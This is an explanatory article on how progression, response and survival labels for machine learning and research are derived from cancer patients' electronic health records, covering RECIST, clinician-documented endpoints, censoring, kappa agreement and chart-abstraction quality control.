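# The reliability of machine-learning labels and outcomes derived from cancer patients' electronic health records

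## Cancer records, outcomes and the measures of label accuracy

An electronic health record (EHR) is a clinic's digital record of a patient's care. It contains coded fields, such as diagnosis codes, drug orders and laboratory results, and free text, such as physicians' notes and radiology reports. Clinics keep these records to treat patients and send bills. Researchers reuse them as real-world data, meaning health data that clinics collect in routine care rather than under a trial protocol. They use these data to study how cancer patients fare outside clinical trials and to train machine-learning models that predict how a given patient will fare.

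Both uses require an outcome for each patient: whether the cancer grew or shrank, whether the patient died, and when. A label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict or that researchers test it against. Cancer records often don't state this value directly, so a person, a set of rules or a language model has to derive it from several documents and can get it wrong.

### One patient's record

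Ruth is an invented patient, aged 67. On 3 March 2023 a biopsy shows lung cancer, which has already spread. Her clinic enters the code C34, which covers malignant tumours of the bronchus and lung in the international coding system ICD-10. On 1 April she receives her first infusion, and the clinic records the drug order and its date in a coded field. A scan in June shows no change. On 20 September a radiologist's report describes a larger tumour and a new spot in the liver. A week later her oncologist writes in a note that the cancer has progressed and the treatment must change, and the order for the new drug follows on 4 October. In December Ruth moves in with her daughter in another state. Her last visit to the first clinic is on 12 December, and her new clinic keeps a separate record. She dies on 2 March 2024. The state registers her death, but nobody tells the first clinic, and its record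 still lists her as living.

The diagnosis, drugs and laboratory results each have their own field in the record. So does the date of death, though that field stays empty until someone fills it in. Metastasis has codes too, but clinics use them unevenly. *Real-world treatment patterns and outcomes for patients with extensive-stage small-cell lung cancer*, which used only structured fields, reported that many patients had no documented site of metastasis. *Using Electronic Health Records to Classify Cancer Site and Metastasis* reported that diagnosis codes combined with computer processing of notes detected possible metastasis more sensitively than cancer registry, treatment-plan or medication data did.

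Progression, the worsening of the cancer, usually has no field at all. Bryant, Zamora‐Resendiz and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence to unlock real‐world evidence in clinical oncology*, list symptoms, radiological findings and the patient's general fitness among the facts that sit mainly in free text. That text is scattered. The Mayo Clinic's record system contains at least 31 types of clinical document, and the team behind *Efficient and Accurate Extracting of Unstructured EHRs on Cancer Therapy Responses* took lung cancer responses from four of them. (A popular figure puts the unstructured share of EHR data at 80%, but *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* traces it to business data, so it is no guide to cancer records.)

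Searching for the word "progression" does not reliably identify notes that report it. In *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records* (Lambert, Khan and colleagues, 2025), trained research assistants read physicians' notes on people with stage 4 cancer in Manitoba, Canada. Of 23,789 breast cancer notes, 3,884 reported progression, while another 4,324 mentioned it without establishing that the patient had it. In those notes, the oncologist only suspected progression, the tumour had grown too little to justify a change of treatment, or the word did not refer to the tumour, as in symptoms that were "progressing well". Some notes also opened with the header "PROGRESS NOTE", which the team deleted before training its models.

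An obvious remedy is to record progression in a structured field. The ICAREdata project tried this at ten sites that were taking part in cancer trials. Clinicians entered disease status and changes of treatment plan, and the researchers compared the entries with the trials' own databases. *Feasibility of structuring electronic health record data to facilitate real-world data research* (2025) reports 79% concordance for treatment changes but only 34% for disease status. When both systems contained a disease evaluation, they agreed 87% of the time. This figure is based on only 15 evaluations, but it suggests that missing entries were a bigger problem than wrong ones. The work was also more burdensome for sites than the project had intended, according to *Challenges in Automating Extraction of Real-World Radiographic Images and Adverse Events*. When such fields are left empty, the information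 remains in free text, which *Operational Informatics in Cancer Centers* describes as a significant limitation on reusing records.

Ruth's move creates a different kind of gap. *Real-World Data* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to drug makers on health records and insurance claims, separates information that a source was meant to hold but lacks from information that it was never meant to collect. Ruth's date of death is the first kind of missing information, and in most systems her progression is the second. A record also grows only when the patient has contact with the health system. The first clinic has no entries for Ruth after 12 December, and such a gap looks the same whether a patient has recovered, got worse or gone elsewhere. For this reason, *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of a large lung cancer cohort,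 lists missed deaths and missed outside treatment among its limitations.

### Survival, progression and censoring

Overall survival is the time from a stated starting point to death from any cause. Progression-free survival (PFS) is the time to progression or death, whichever comes first. In FDA's *Clinical Trial Endpoints for the Approval of Cancer Drugs and Biologics* (2018), both are measured from randomization, when a trial assigns a patient to a treatment by chance. FDA's 2025 draft guidance on overall survival still refers drug makers to that document for the choice of endpoints. Routine care has no randomization, so researchers must choose another starting point. They usually choose the first day of treatment, but some count from diagnosis, as *A methodology to extract outcomes from routine healthcare data* does for lung cancer.

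Ruth survived 11 months from her first infusion and 12 months from her diagnosis. Her progression-free survival is about 5.7 months if progression is dated from the scan, 5.9 months if it is dated from the oncologist's note, and 6.1 months if a researcher who has only the drug orders treats the new drug as the sign of progression. These choices make little difference for Ruth. They would matter more for a patient whose treatment changed because of side effects, since a researcher relying on drug orders would record a progression that never happened.

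A researcher with only the first clinic's record knows that Ruth was alive at 8.4 months but not what happened afterwards. The researcher would usually censor her, ending her follow-up on 12 December without an event. She counts as a survivor up to that date and then drops out of the calculation. Censoring assumes, as FDA explains, that patients whose follow-up stops have the same risk from then on as patients who remain under observation and have not yet had the event. If Ruth moved because she was too ill to live alone, the assumption is false, and censoring patients like her makes survival look longer than it was.

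Researchers usually draw such data as a Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of patients still free of the event at each point in time. Suppose ten patients start treatment. In month 3 one of them progresses, and the curve falls from 100% to 90%. In month 4 another moves away. The curve stays level, but only eight patients remain under observation. In month 6 one of those eight progresses, and the curve falls by an eighth, to 79%. In general, the height at time t is the product of (1 − d/n) over all event times up to t, where d of the n patients still under observation have the event at each time. If the patient who moved away progressed in month 5 at another clinic, a curve that included that event would end at 70%.

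Researchers often compare two groups using a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which events occur among patients who have not yet had one, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. In a test group of 140 people with breast cancer, Lambert and colleagues found a hazard ratio for progression of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.98) for patients aged 65 or over compared with younger patients. Progression therefore appeared in the older patients' notes at about 62% of the younger patients' rate. The older patients' cancers may have grown more slowly, or doctors may have examined these patients less often and so found progression later.

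### Reliability, validity and the two-by-two table

A label can be good in two senses. It is reliable if two readings of the same record agree, and valid if the reading matches the patient's disease. Chart abstraction, in which trained people read a record and enter defined facts into a form, can be reliable without being valid. Some tumours swell for a time under immunotherapy before they shrink, which oncologists call pseudoprogression. If an oncologist takes the swelling for growth and writes "progression", two careful abstractors will both copy the mistake. The reverse does not hold. When two abstractors disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so poor reliability rules out good validity for both. (The word has another sense in regulation: FDA uses "reliability" for the accuracy, completeness and traceability of data taken together.)

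Researchers measure a label's validity by comparing it with a reference standard, the source they treat as correct. In *Predictive Value of Clinical Judgment of Tumour Progression in Phase II Trials*, for example, clinicians judged from clinical signs whether a patient's tumour had progressed, and the researchers checked those judgments against RECIST, the rules that trials use to assess response and progression from tumour measurements on scans.

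| | Progression by RECIST | No progression by RECIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician judged that the tumour had progressed | a = 28 | b = 1 | 29 |
| Clinician saw no sign of progression | c = 47 | d = 18 | 65 |
| Total | 75 | 19 | 94 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, the share of true events that the label catches, is a/(a + c) = 28/75, or 37%.
- Specificity, the share of true non-events that it leaves unlabelled, is d/(b + d) = 18/19, or 95%.
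- Positive predictive value, the share of labelled events that are real, is a/(a + b) = 28/29, or 97%.
- Negative predictive value, the share of labelled non-events that are truly event-free, is d/(c + d) = 18/65, or 28%.

These clinicians were nearly always right when they suspected progression, but they missed most of it because 47 patients had growth on planned scans and no clinical sign of it. The 37% should not be applied to oncologists' notes in general, since oncologists normally have the scan report when they write them.

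The predictive values depend on how common the event is. Four in five of these patients had progressed. If only one in five had, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 64% and a negative predictive value of 86%. Predictive values measured in one group of patients are therefore unreliable for another with a different rate of progression. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups, and the FDA recommends that researchers measure performance in a large, representative sample of the patients they are studying.

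Machine-learning papers often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of positive predictive value (which they call precision) and sensitivity (which they call recall). It equals 2a/(2a + b + c), here 56/104, or 0.54. The formula omits cell d, so the score does not count the event-free patients whom a program labels correctly. This suits a search for rare events but suits a survival study less well, because a false event there ends a patient's PFS too early.

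### Agreement between two readers

*Overview of approaches to estimate real-world disease progression in lung cancer* (Amorrortu, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) found across 40 studies that progression often has no universally accepted reference standard. In such cases, the FDA accepts that validation may be limited to measuring agreement between methods, as a percentage or as kappa.

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. *Beyond kappa* gives the formula as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). The observed agreement, p_o, is the share of cases on which the raters match. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would match if each kept the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned them independently of the other rater. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

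Suppose two abstractors rate 200 patients. Both say "progressed" for 170 and "not progressed" for 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each says "progressed" for 10 of those. The observed agreement is 180/200, or 90%. Each abstractor says "progressed" for 180 patients, or 90%, so by chance both would say "progressed" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of patients and "not progressed" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each abstractor had said "progressed" for half of the patients, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

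Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It becomes evident in the simulations of *High Agreement and High Prevalence* once more than 60% of cases are positive, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case of high agreement in which kappa is negative. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* reviews the objection that two abstractors may say "progressed" so often because most patients really have progressed, and that kappa attributes agreement from their shared skill to chance. Kappa's model of chance also assumes that raters always guess, which people reading charts are unlikely to do. An alternative called AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the same 200 patients.

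But the low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. At least one abstractor recorded "not progressed" for 30 patients, but both did so for only ten of them. This is a concern for anyone who needs to know which patients remained free of progression, and it isn't apparent from the 90% figure or the AC1 value. The four counts are more informative than any single coefficient. Kappa could also differ between patients and notes, even if the readers were equally careful with both, because progression may be more common in one than in the other. In the breast cancer test group of Lambert and colleagues, 55% of the patients had progressed at some point, but only 13% of the notes reported progression.

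### One label, two uses

Once someone has determined that Ruth's cancer progressed on 20 September 2023, the same label can be used both to plot a Kaplan-Meier curve and to train a model. Lambert and colleagues used their chart review to train and test language models and to calculate the observed curves and hazard ratios. Manual abstraction was the most frequent source of gold-standard data for automated methods in the lung cancer studies that Amorrortu and colleagues reviewed.

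The decisions made in defining a label affect both the models trained on it and the tests that use it. For *Artificial intelligence-aided clinical annotation of a large multi-cancer genomic dataset*, annotators marked the cancer in each scan report and oncologist's note as improving, worsening, stable, mixed or indeterminate. The researchers then reduced these marks to two yes-or-no labels, improving and worsening, and counted a mixed result as neither, so a patient with one growing tumour and one shrinking tumour counts as not worsening. A model trained on such labels also learns this convention, and testing it against labels made in the same way will not reveal the convention's effect.

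Errors can arise while clinicians are creating the record, if a scan is late, an oncologist misjudges it or leaves it out of the note, or the patient receives care or dies elsewhere. They can also arise later, when researchers define the outcome, when a person or program misreads the text or picks the wrong date, or when someone matches a patient to the wrong death record. The reference standard used to check the label can also be wrong.

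## Choosing a definition of progression and response

An oncologist's note that a patient's cancer has progressed can be enough to guide treatment, but a trial in solid tumours would typically require measurements under RECIST, currently version 1.1. Researchers who work from routine records must either reconstruct those measurements or define progression in some other way.

### How RECIST works

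Before treatment starts, a radiologist picks up to five tumours as target lesions, each at least 10 mm across and no more than two in any one organ. The radiologist adds up their longest diameters, using the short axis for lymph nodes. All other disease, such as smaller tumours or fluid around the lungs, is called non-target disease, and the radiologist assesses it by eye. The trial's protocol sets the dates of the later scans, and the radiologist measures the same targets on each one.

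The cancer has progressed if the sum of diameters is at least 20% and at least 5 mm above the smallest sum so far, if non-target disease has unmistakably grown, or if an unmistakable new lesion has appeared. A partial response is a fall in the sum of at least 30% from its value before treatment. A complete response means all the lesions have disappeared and the lymph nodes have shrunk to normal size. Anything in between is stable disease.

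Growth is measured from the patient's lowest sum, and shrinkage from the sum at the start of treatment. If a patient's sum falls from 100 mm to 50 mm and then rises to 62 mm, it is 24% above its lowest value, which counts as progression. But it is still 38% below where it was when treatment began, and a doctor might well continue the drug.

Suppose Ruth's target lesions added up to 60 mm before treatment, 58 mm in June and 68 mm in September. The rise since June is 10 mm, or 17%, which is too small to count as progression under RECIST. She would therefore meet the RECIST definition of progression on 20 September only if the radiologist was sure that the new spot in her liver was a tumour.

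### Why routine records rarely support it

Flatiron Health, a US company in the Roche group, sells research data drawn from cancer clinics' records. It tried to apply RECIST to the charts of 26 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer. *Generating Real-World Tumor Burden Endpoints from Electronic Health Record Data* (2019) reports that the team established whether the cancer had progressed in only six of them. According to Flatiron's own account of the work, *Is the cancer better or worse?* (Miksad, 2019), the radiology reports were clear about whether a cancer was better or worse but seldom listed the size of each tumour. The team had no images to measure the tumours from.

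Even a report full of measurements may not be enough to apply RECIST. *Regarding RECIST in retrospective studies* (Wu, Schwartz and Bates, 2025) points out that routine scans come at irregular intervals, cover different parts of the body and use different kinds of machine. A different radiologist often reads the second scan and may measure different tumours.

Access to the images would solve part of the problem, but few data companies have it. Friends of Cancer Research, a non-profit in Washington, asked seven of them what their records held for about 200 lung cancer patients each. *Evaluation of Real-World Tumor Response Derived From Electronic Health Record Data Sources* (McKelvey, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues, 2024) reports that four companies had images for at least some patients, but only two had images an independent radiologist could use. Written reports were much more common. The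 median company had at least one report for 97% of its patients, but had reports from both before and after the start of treatment for only 75%.

Radiologists who obtain routine scans have to adapt RECIST because the imaging is patchy. *Adapting RECIST for Real World Data* describes a method in which they choose new target lesions for each line of treatment and do not automatically count a new lesion as progression if earlier scans did not cover that part of the body. They also leave brain lesions and fluid out of the progression criteria. These changes are reasonable, but cancer that spreads only to the brain would count as progression in a trial and not under the adapted rules.

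### The radiologist's report and the oncologist's note

When tumour measurements are unavailable, researchers can use the conclusions that doctors wrote down. In a radiology-anchored definition, the abstractor finds the first radiology report that describes growth or new tumours and records the date of that scan. This works even if the oncologist's notes lack detail. However, it misses worsening that first appears as pain, on physical examination or in a blood test, and it can miss slow growth. If each report compares a scan only with the previous one, three successive increases of 8% may each be described as "slightly larger", even though the total increase is 26%.

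A clinician-anchored definition uses the treating oncologist's conclusion. *Concordance of real-world versus conventional progression-free survival from a phase 3 trial* (Huang Bartlett, Mardekian and colleagues, 2020) describes Flatiron's version. The abstractor looks for a clinician's statement that the cancer has progressed, then records the date of the earliest evidence the clinician cites, such as a scan, or the date of the note if the clinician cites no other evidence. For Ruth, the abstractor would take the judgement from the note of 27 September and the date from the scan of 20 September.

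The oncologist knows the patient's symptoms and may recognise swelling during immunotherapy as pseudoprogression, while a radiologist who sees only the images may not. But this definition depends on what the oncologist wrote and why. Wu and colleagues warn that side effects and the availability of another treatment can bias a judgement of progression. An oncologist who has no better treatment to offer has less reason to declare that the current drug has failed.

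Flatiron compared the two definitions, and a combination of them, in 200 people with advanced lung cancer. The dates matched 90% of the time. A change of treatment or some other expected event accompanied the first progression in 124 of 173 patients (72%) under the clinician-anchored definition and in 121 of 180 (67%) under the radiology-anchored one. Median PFS was 5.5 months under the clinician-anchored definition and 4.9 months under the radiology-anchored one, with overlapping confidence intervals. The gap might arise because radiologists mention growth that oncologists decide to watch. The abstractors preferred the clinician's notes because they gave more context, and Flatiron chose to rely on those notes, supported by radiology reports. Nobody reread the scans, so the comparison doesn't show which definition was closer to the state of the tumours.

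Researchers can also combine the two sources. Counting progression when either source mentions it catches more events than requiring both to mention it, but it also includes more false ones and gives earlier dates. The record may also lack one of the sources if a scan was done at another hospital. *Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival* tested both rules at four North American academic centres, using records curated separately by source under the PRISSMM model. Progression dates correlated more closely with survival when both sources were required than when either was enough. In lung cancer, the correlation was 0.76 for both sources, 0.61 for either source, 0.71 for the oncologist alone and 0.63 for imaging alone.

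### Flatiron's definition on a large scale

Griffith, Miksad and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Feasibility and Performance of Real-World Tumor Progression End Points*, applied Flatiron's approach to 30,276 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. Abstractors found at least one progression in 16,606 of them (55%) and took a median of 18 minutes per chart. Two abstractors independently read each chart in a random sample of 1,065. Their agreement on whether the cancer had progressed was 0.94. Their agreement on when it had progressed, measured in 358 patients, was 0.85 when dates up to 30 days apart counted as agreeing.

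Of the patients with a recorded progression, 68% later died, stopped treatment or started a new one. The labels for the other 32% may still be correct. When Flatiron's researchers reread similar charts from patients with other cancers, they found that some had received radiotherapy, which the data did not include, and some had stayed on the same drug because they or their doctors wanted to. Others had left the clinic's care, for instance for a hospice.

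That rereading was part of a 2022 study in which Flatiron tried the method on metastatic breast cancer, advanced melanoma, small-cell lung cancer, metastatic kidney cancer and advanced cancer of the stomach or oesophagus. The groups ranged from 152 to 884 patients. The researchers checked whether oncologists also relied on evidence such as physical examinations or tumour markers, and had to adapt the definition for the first three cancers. In 88% to 97% of cases, pairs of abstractors agreed on whether the patient had progressed. When both found a progression, they gave the same date in 60% to 73% of cases, and dates within 30 days of each other in 77% to 86%.

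The definition also picked up most of the patients who were likely to have progressed. Between 55% and 72% of patients had a recorded progression after starting their first treatment, compared with 89% to 94% of those who went on to a second. This is a fair but incomplete check on sensitivity. Oncologists have most reason to write "progression" in a note when a patient changes treatment, so the higher figures are a poor guide to how well the definition detects progression in patients who got worse and received no further treatment.

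### Why correlation with survival is weak evidence

The Flatiron teams had no scan readings to check against, so they tested whether patients with longer PFS also lived longer. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures put patients in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Griffith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between real-world PFS and overall survival. In the five cancers studied later, it ranged from 0.52 in melanoma to 0.82 in small-cell lung cancer.

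These correlations do not by themselves validate the progression labels, because PFS ends at progression or death, so deaths count in both PFS and overall survival. If an abstractor never recorded a progression, every patient's PFS would end at death and equal overall survival, and the correlation would be 1 even though the abstractor had missed every progression.

Time to progression leaves deaths out, and with that measure the correlation with survival in Griffith and colleagues' data fell to 0.69. The measure is still tied to survival, because cancer cannot progress after death. Any progression date for a patient who dies at four months must be early, while a patient who lives for four years can have a late one. Suppose every patient were given a progression date at random, anywhere between the start of treatment and death. If the risk of death is constant over time, the correlation between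 these dates and survival is 6 ln(3/2) − (3/2) ln 3, or about 0.78. If survival times are instead spread evenly between zero and some maximum, it is 0.67. A correlation of 0.69 is therefore no evidence that the dates are right.

The same problem affects the comparison of the "either" and "both" rules. Deaths without progression were rare in those patients (23 of 1,161 with lung cancer), and excluding them barely changed the correlations. But requiring both sources moves the progression date closer to death, which by itself tends to raise the correlation. The "both" rule may be better, but its correlation is only weak evidence of that.

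A good label can still correlate poorly with survival. If effective treatments are available after progression, patients may live long afterwards, and even a perfectly dated progression will predict survival poorly. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, note that researchers must validate PFS as a stand-in for survival separately for each disease and each treatment. The low correlation for melanoma could reflect later treatments as much as the quality of the notes.

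### Change of treatment as a proxy

Some researchers use drug records instead of the notes. Time to treatment discontinuation runs from the first dose until the patient stops the drug for any reason, and time to next treatment runs until a new drug starts. Both are easy to compute because the dates are usually in coded fields. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should seriously consider these measures in place of RECIST-defined PFS in retrospective studies, and cite evidence that both agree well with PFS in trials.

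Stopping a treatment or starting the next one is an imperfect proxy for progression. Patients also stop drugs because of side effects, and some stay on a failing drug because there is no alternative. Many courses of chemotherapy end after a planned number of cycles, whether or not the tumour has grown. In the colorectal cancer patients of *Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival*, the median time to stopping treatment was 4.3 months, while median progression-free survival was 14.4 months when both the scan and the oncologist had to indicate progression. Time to stopping treatment had almost no correlation with overall survival (0.13), and time to starting the next treatment had a modest correlation (0.39). Correlation with survival can't prove that a progression label is accurate, but the ten-month gap strongly suggests that most of these patients stopped treatment for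 reasons other than progression.

The proxies are more plausible for drugs that patients take until the drugs stop working. The same researchers found that stopping treatment tracked survival better in lung cancer patients on oral targeted drugs than in those on chemotherapy, possibly because the targeted drugs have fewer severe side effects.

Some studies also use proxies to define PFS. Among the lung cancer studies that Amorrortu and colleagues reviewed, one ended real-world PFS when a new line of therapy began, and another when a patient entered hospice. An older study required both a change of chemotherapy and tumor growth on a radiology report. Two papers that report "real-world PFS" may therefore have measured different things.

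### Response without measurements

Response, the shrinkage of a tumour under treatment, raises the same difficulty. Huang Bartlett and colleagues set Flatiron's categories beside those of RECIST:

| Category | RECIST 1.1 | Clinician-documented response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | All target lesions gone, lymph nodes under 10 mm | All visible disease gone |
| Partial response | Sum of diameters down by at least 30% | Some or all areas smaller, none larger |
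| Stable disease | Too little change for any other category | No overall change, including cases where some lesions grew and others shrank |
| Progressive disease | Sum up by at least 20% and 5 mm, or a new lesion | Any increase in visible disease, or a new lesion |

Response as recorded in the oncologist's notes has no size thresholds. A tumour that shrinks by 15% counts as a partial response if the oncologist calls it smaller, but as stable disease under RECIST. *Concordance of Clinician-Documented and Imaging Response* (Ma, Bellomo and colleagues, 2022) compared the oncologists' notes for 100 people with stage IV lung cancer with radiologists' readings of their routine scans under a modified RECIST. The notes gave 64 responders and the radiologists found 43. When a response also had to be confirmed later, the numbers were 40 and 29. The two methods agreed on about 71% to 74% of patients.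 They disagreed mainly because the notes had no thresholds and some scans were missing.

*Implementing real-world RECIST-based tumor response assessment*, a smaller comparison, found slightly better agreement. Its radiologist reread the archived scans of 30 patients and agreed with the oncologists' notes in 77% of cases. The radiologist and the oncologists never disagreed so much that one saw a response where the other saw progression, so the disagreements were mostly about borderline amounts of change. Such disagreements matter less to a doctor than to someone calculating a response rate.

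The seven-company study by McKelvey and colleagues used only clinicians' assessments, since these were the most consistently available. Staff from the companies and the FDA co-wrote it. All the patients had metastatic lung cancer and received platinum chemotherapy, and each company applied the same protocol to its own data. Response rates ranged from 38% to 53%, with a median of 46.5%. No company checked its labels against scans, so the similar rates may reflect similar habits among oncologists as well as similar tumours.

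The response rate also depends on how researchers count patients who have no assessment. At the median company, 22.5% of patients had none, and the protocol kept them in the denominator, in effect as non-responders. Dividing by assessed patients only, as Flatiron's response measure does, would raise a rate of 46.5% to about 60%. Both choices can bias the rate. The patients without an assessment had the shortest survival, so many were probably too ill to reach a first scan, and leaving them out makes a drug look more effective than it was.

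A definition also needs a rule for mixed results, where a patient has one growing and one shrinking tumour. Flatiron's categories class such patients as stable, whereas the seven-company protocol put them in a separate category and counted a mixed result as the end of a response. The length of responses varied considerably between the companies.

### Comparisons with trial results

Another way to test a definition is to see whether it reproduces a trial's results in similar patients. PALOMA-2 tested Pfizer's breast cancer drug palbociclib in combination with letrozole, a hormone treatment. Huang Bartlett and colleagues, who worked for Pfizer and Flatiron, compared the 222 women in the trial who received letrozole and a placebo with 107 women in Flatiron's data who received letrozole alone. The women in routine care were eight years older on average. The researchers therefore weighted the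 patients to make the two groups similar in age, general fitness, spread of disease and several other respects, although a difference in race remained.

Median PFS was 18.4 months in routine care and 16.6 months in the trial, with a hazard ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.56). Response rates were 41.8% and 39.4%. The authors concluded that the results increase confidence in real-world progression and response as endpoints. The results are encouraging, but the interval is also consistent with a progression rate in the trial 31% lower or 56% higher than in routine care. A difference that large could change the conclusion about a drug.

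Similar averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Trial patients had scans every 12 weeks, while routine patients had them when their doctors chose. Oncologists in routine care may declare progression early because of pain, or miss it because they ordered no scan. This study censored women who changed treatment without a recorded progression, so a missed progression would have lengthened PFS. The two groups also contained different women. Ma and colleagues compared two readings of the same patients and found a difference of 21 percentage points in response, which a comparison of separate groups could easily have hidden.

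Flatiron has also made this comparison for other treatments, using 12 groups of lung cancer patients built to match arms of seven trials. Response rates in the groups differed from those in the trial arms by a median of 1.7 percentage points, and the largest gap was 44% against 55%. All seven trials had supported FDA approvals, so the comparison did not include drugs that failed. Flatiron reports consistent results for response and PFS in a separate lung cancer comparison it made with Genentech, which, like Flatiron, belongs to Roche.

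### Rules for blood cancers

Health records often contain better evidence of progression for blood cancers. Myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells in the bone marrow, usually releases an abnormal protein into the blood, and the international criteria define progression largely by laboratory values. The protein level in the blood must rise by at least 25% and at least 0.5 g/dL above its lowest level, and a second test must confirm the rise. A program can apply this rule using coded fields alone, without clinical notes. But in routine care, clinics often skip the confirming test or the urine tests that the criteria also require. Flexible versions of the criteria accept a single result or don't require the missing tests. If a patient's protein level rises from a low of 1.0 g/dL to 1.6 and falls to 1.1 at the next test, the patient has progressed under a rule that accepts a single result, but not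 under the strict rule. The flexible rule detects more real progressions but also counts more laboratory noise as progression, and errors in identifying progression cause errors in PFS.

For lymphoma, trials use the Lugano criteria, which rely on PET scans. The patient receives a radioactive sugar that active tumours absorb. The radiologist then scores the brightest tumour from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the blood vessels in the chest and with the liver. Scores of 1 to 3 generally mean a complete response, even if a lump remains.

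*A novel real-world data methodology for lymphoma outcome classification* (Swain, Klink and colleagues, 2026) adapted these criteria to routine records. Its authors worked for Cardinal Health, whose network of clinics supplied the data, and for the FDA. Clinic staff filled in a form with details from the scans and reports of 178 people with diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, and an algorithm derived the response from these details. The five-point score was missing from 17% of the reports, so the researchers filled it in from the recorded brightness of the tumour, using standard values for the liver and chest where those were missing too. When they did the same for patients whose score was known, the response category changed for 6% of scans. Two radiologists then classified the same scans without seeing the rest of the record. They disagreed on about one scan in six, and an oncologist helped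 to settle these disagreements.

| Source of the response | Complete response | Agreement with central review | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's entry in the chart | 63.5% | 77.0% | 0.40 |
| Real-world Lugano algorithm | 81.5% | 87.9% | 0.52 |
| Blinded central review | 83.1% | – | – |

The algorithm came much closer to the central review than the physicians did, but it is harder to judge how close, because so many patients had a complete response. Labeling all 178 patients "complete response" without looking at any scans would have matched the central review 83.1% of the time, more often than the physicians did and only five percentage points less often than the algorithm. Those labels would have a kappa of zero, so kappa is more informative here than percent agreement. According to the paper, the method also had an advantage because the algorithm and the radiologists worked from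 the same scans. The study covered only the first response to treatment, in patients who had a usable scan both before and after treatment began, so the result does not extend to progression or to patients without scans.

### What the doctor judged or what a trial would have measured

The physicians in the lymphoma study were not necessarily wrong about the patients they left out, since Swain and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may wait for a second scan before writing "complete response". If so, the chart entries record when the doctor became confident of the response, while the central review recorded how one pair of scans looked. Researchers disagree about which of these a label should capture.

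The argument for using the trial's standard, RECIST, is strongest when routine patients serve as an external control arm for a trial that has no comparison group of its own. If radiologists judge the trial patients by RECIST and oncologists judge the controls in their own words, the difference in definition will look like a difference between treatments. In Ma and colleagues' patients, the same tumours produced a response rate of 43% by RECIST and 64% by oncologists' judgement, so a new drug exactly as good as the old one would appear 21 percentage points worse. Swain and colleagues hope that methods closer to central review will reduce such misclassification and make results easier to reproduce.

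Miksad defends the clinician's judgement, arguing that whether a patient is better, worse or the same overall usually matters more for treatment than a specific number. A patient who asks how long a drug is likely to work wants to know when her doctors will have to change it, and she can't learn that from a 20% threshold. Clinicians also notice things that RECIST wasn't designed to record, such as worsening pain from cancer in the bones. The argument can be judged on its merits, although Flatiron, which sells labels made from clinicians' notes, has a commercial interest in it.

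Wu and colleagues accept that notes can give a reasonable estimate of response, but insist that nobody should equate it with a RECIST response. They would prefer researchers to use a clearly different endpoint, such as time to next treatment. They also note that American, European and British agencies do not favour a particular endpoint in their guidance. Response as recorded in notes and response by RECIST may be converging anyway. *A European Society of Oncologic Imaging (ESOI) survey on the radiological assessment* reports that oncologists increasingly rely on RECIST measurements in daily practice. As they do, more of those measurements will end up in the record.

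The definition should depend on the comparison researchers want to make. For an external control arm, they need scans that radiologists can read by the trial's rules, or at least a sample of patients with both trial-rule and clinician-documented labels to estimate the difference. For two treatments given in the same clinics, clinician-documented progression is a defensible endpoint if doctors declare it equally quickly in both groups. They may not if one drug is known for pseudoprogression or is the last one available. A model trained on clinician-documented labels predicts when an oncologist will declare progression, so it is useful for planning the next treatment but less suitable for studying how fast tumours grow.

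## Abstracting charts by hand and measuring agreement

Whichever definition researchers choose, different people applying it to the same chart have to get the same answer from notes that doctors wrote for other purposes. Zozus, Pieper and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*, cite a review in which chart abstraction had a median error rate about ten times that of other ways of collecting research data. They also found that researchers who rely on abstraction rarely report how they controlled its quality, and report its error rate even less often.

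### The GENIE procedure

The Project GENIE Biopharma Collaborative links genetic tests of patients' tumours to outcomes from their charts. The American Association for Cancer Research coordinates the project with drug companies and four North American cancer centres, and its first phase covers about 7,500 people with six types of cancer. In *A Scalable Quality Assurance Process for Curating Oncology Electronic Health Records*, Lavery, Lepisto and colleagues (2022) describe in detail how the project checks its data and give results for lung, colorectal and breast cancer. Most of them work at the centres that produced the data.

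Abstractors work from written directives that follow PRISSMM, whose name lists the parts of the record it covers: pathology, radiology and other imaging, signs and symptoms, the medical oncologist's assessment, and tumour markers. They read every pathology report, every radiology report except those on plain X-rays and ultrasounds, and one oncologist's note per month. For each scan report and note, they record whether the doctor described cancer and how it was changing. Statisticians, rather than the abstractors, later use these dated entries to work out when the cancer progressed, so anyone who doubts a progression date can trace it to a document.

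Reading one note a month saves a lot of time but makes some dates less precise. According to *Correlation Between Surrogate End Points and Overall Survival*, abstractors read the first note of the month. If Ruth had also seen her oncologist on 6 September, they would read that note and skip the one from 27 September, in which the oncologist declared progression. The first abstracted oncologist's note to show worsening would then be from October, although the radiology report would still date the worsening to 20 September.

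Before the project adds a new type of cancer, quality managers abstract three to five charts to see whether the directives suit that disease. They then train the abstractors on examples and a test case. Next, each centre abstracts 10 to 15 charts, and a manager checks all of them against the record. If the directives change as a result, abstractors at all four centres train again before the main work begins.

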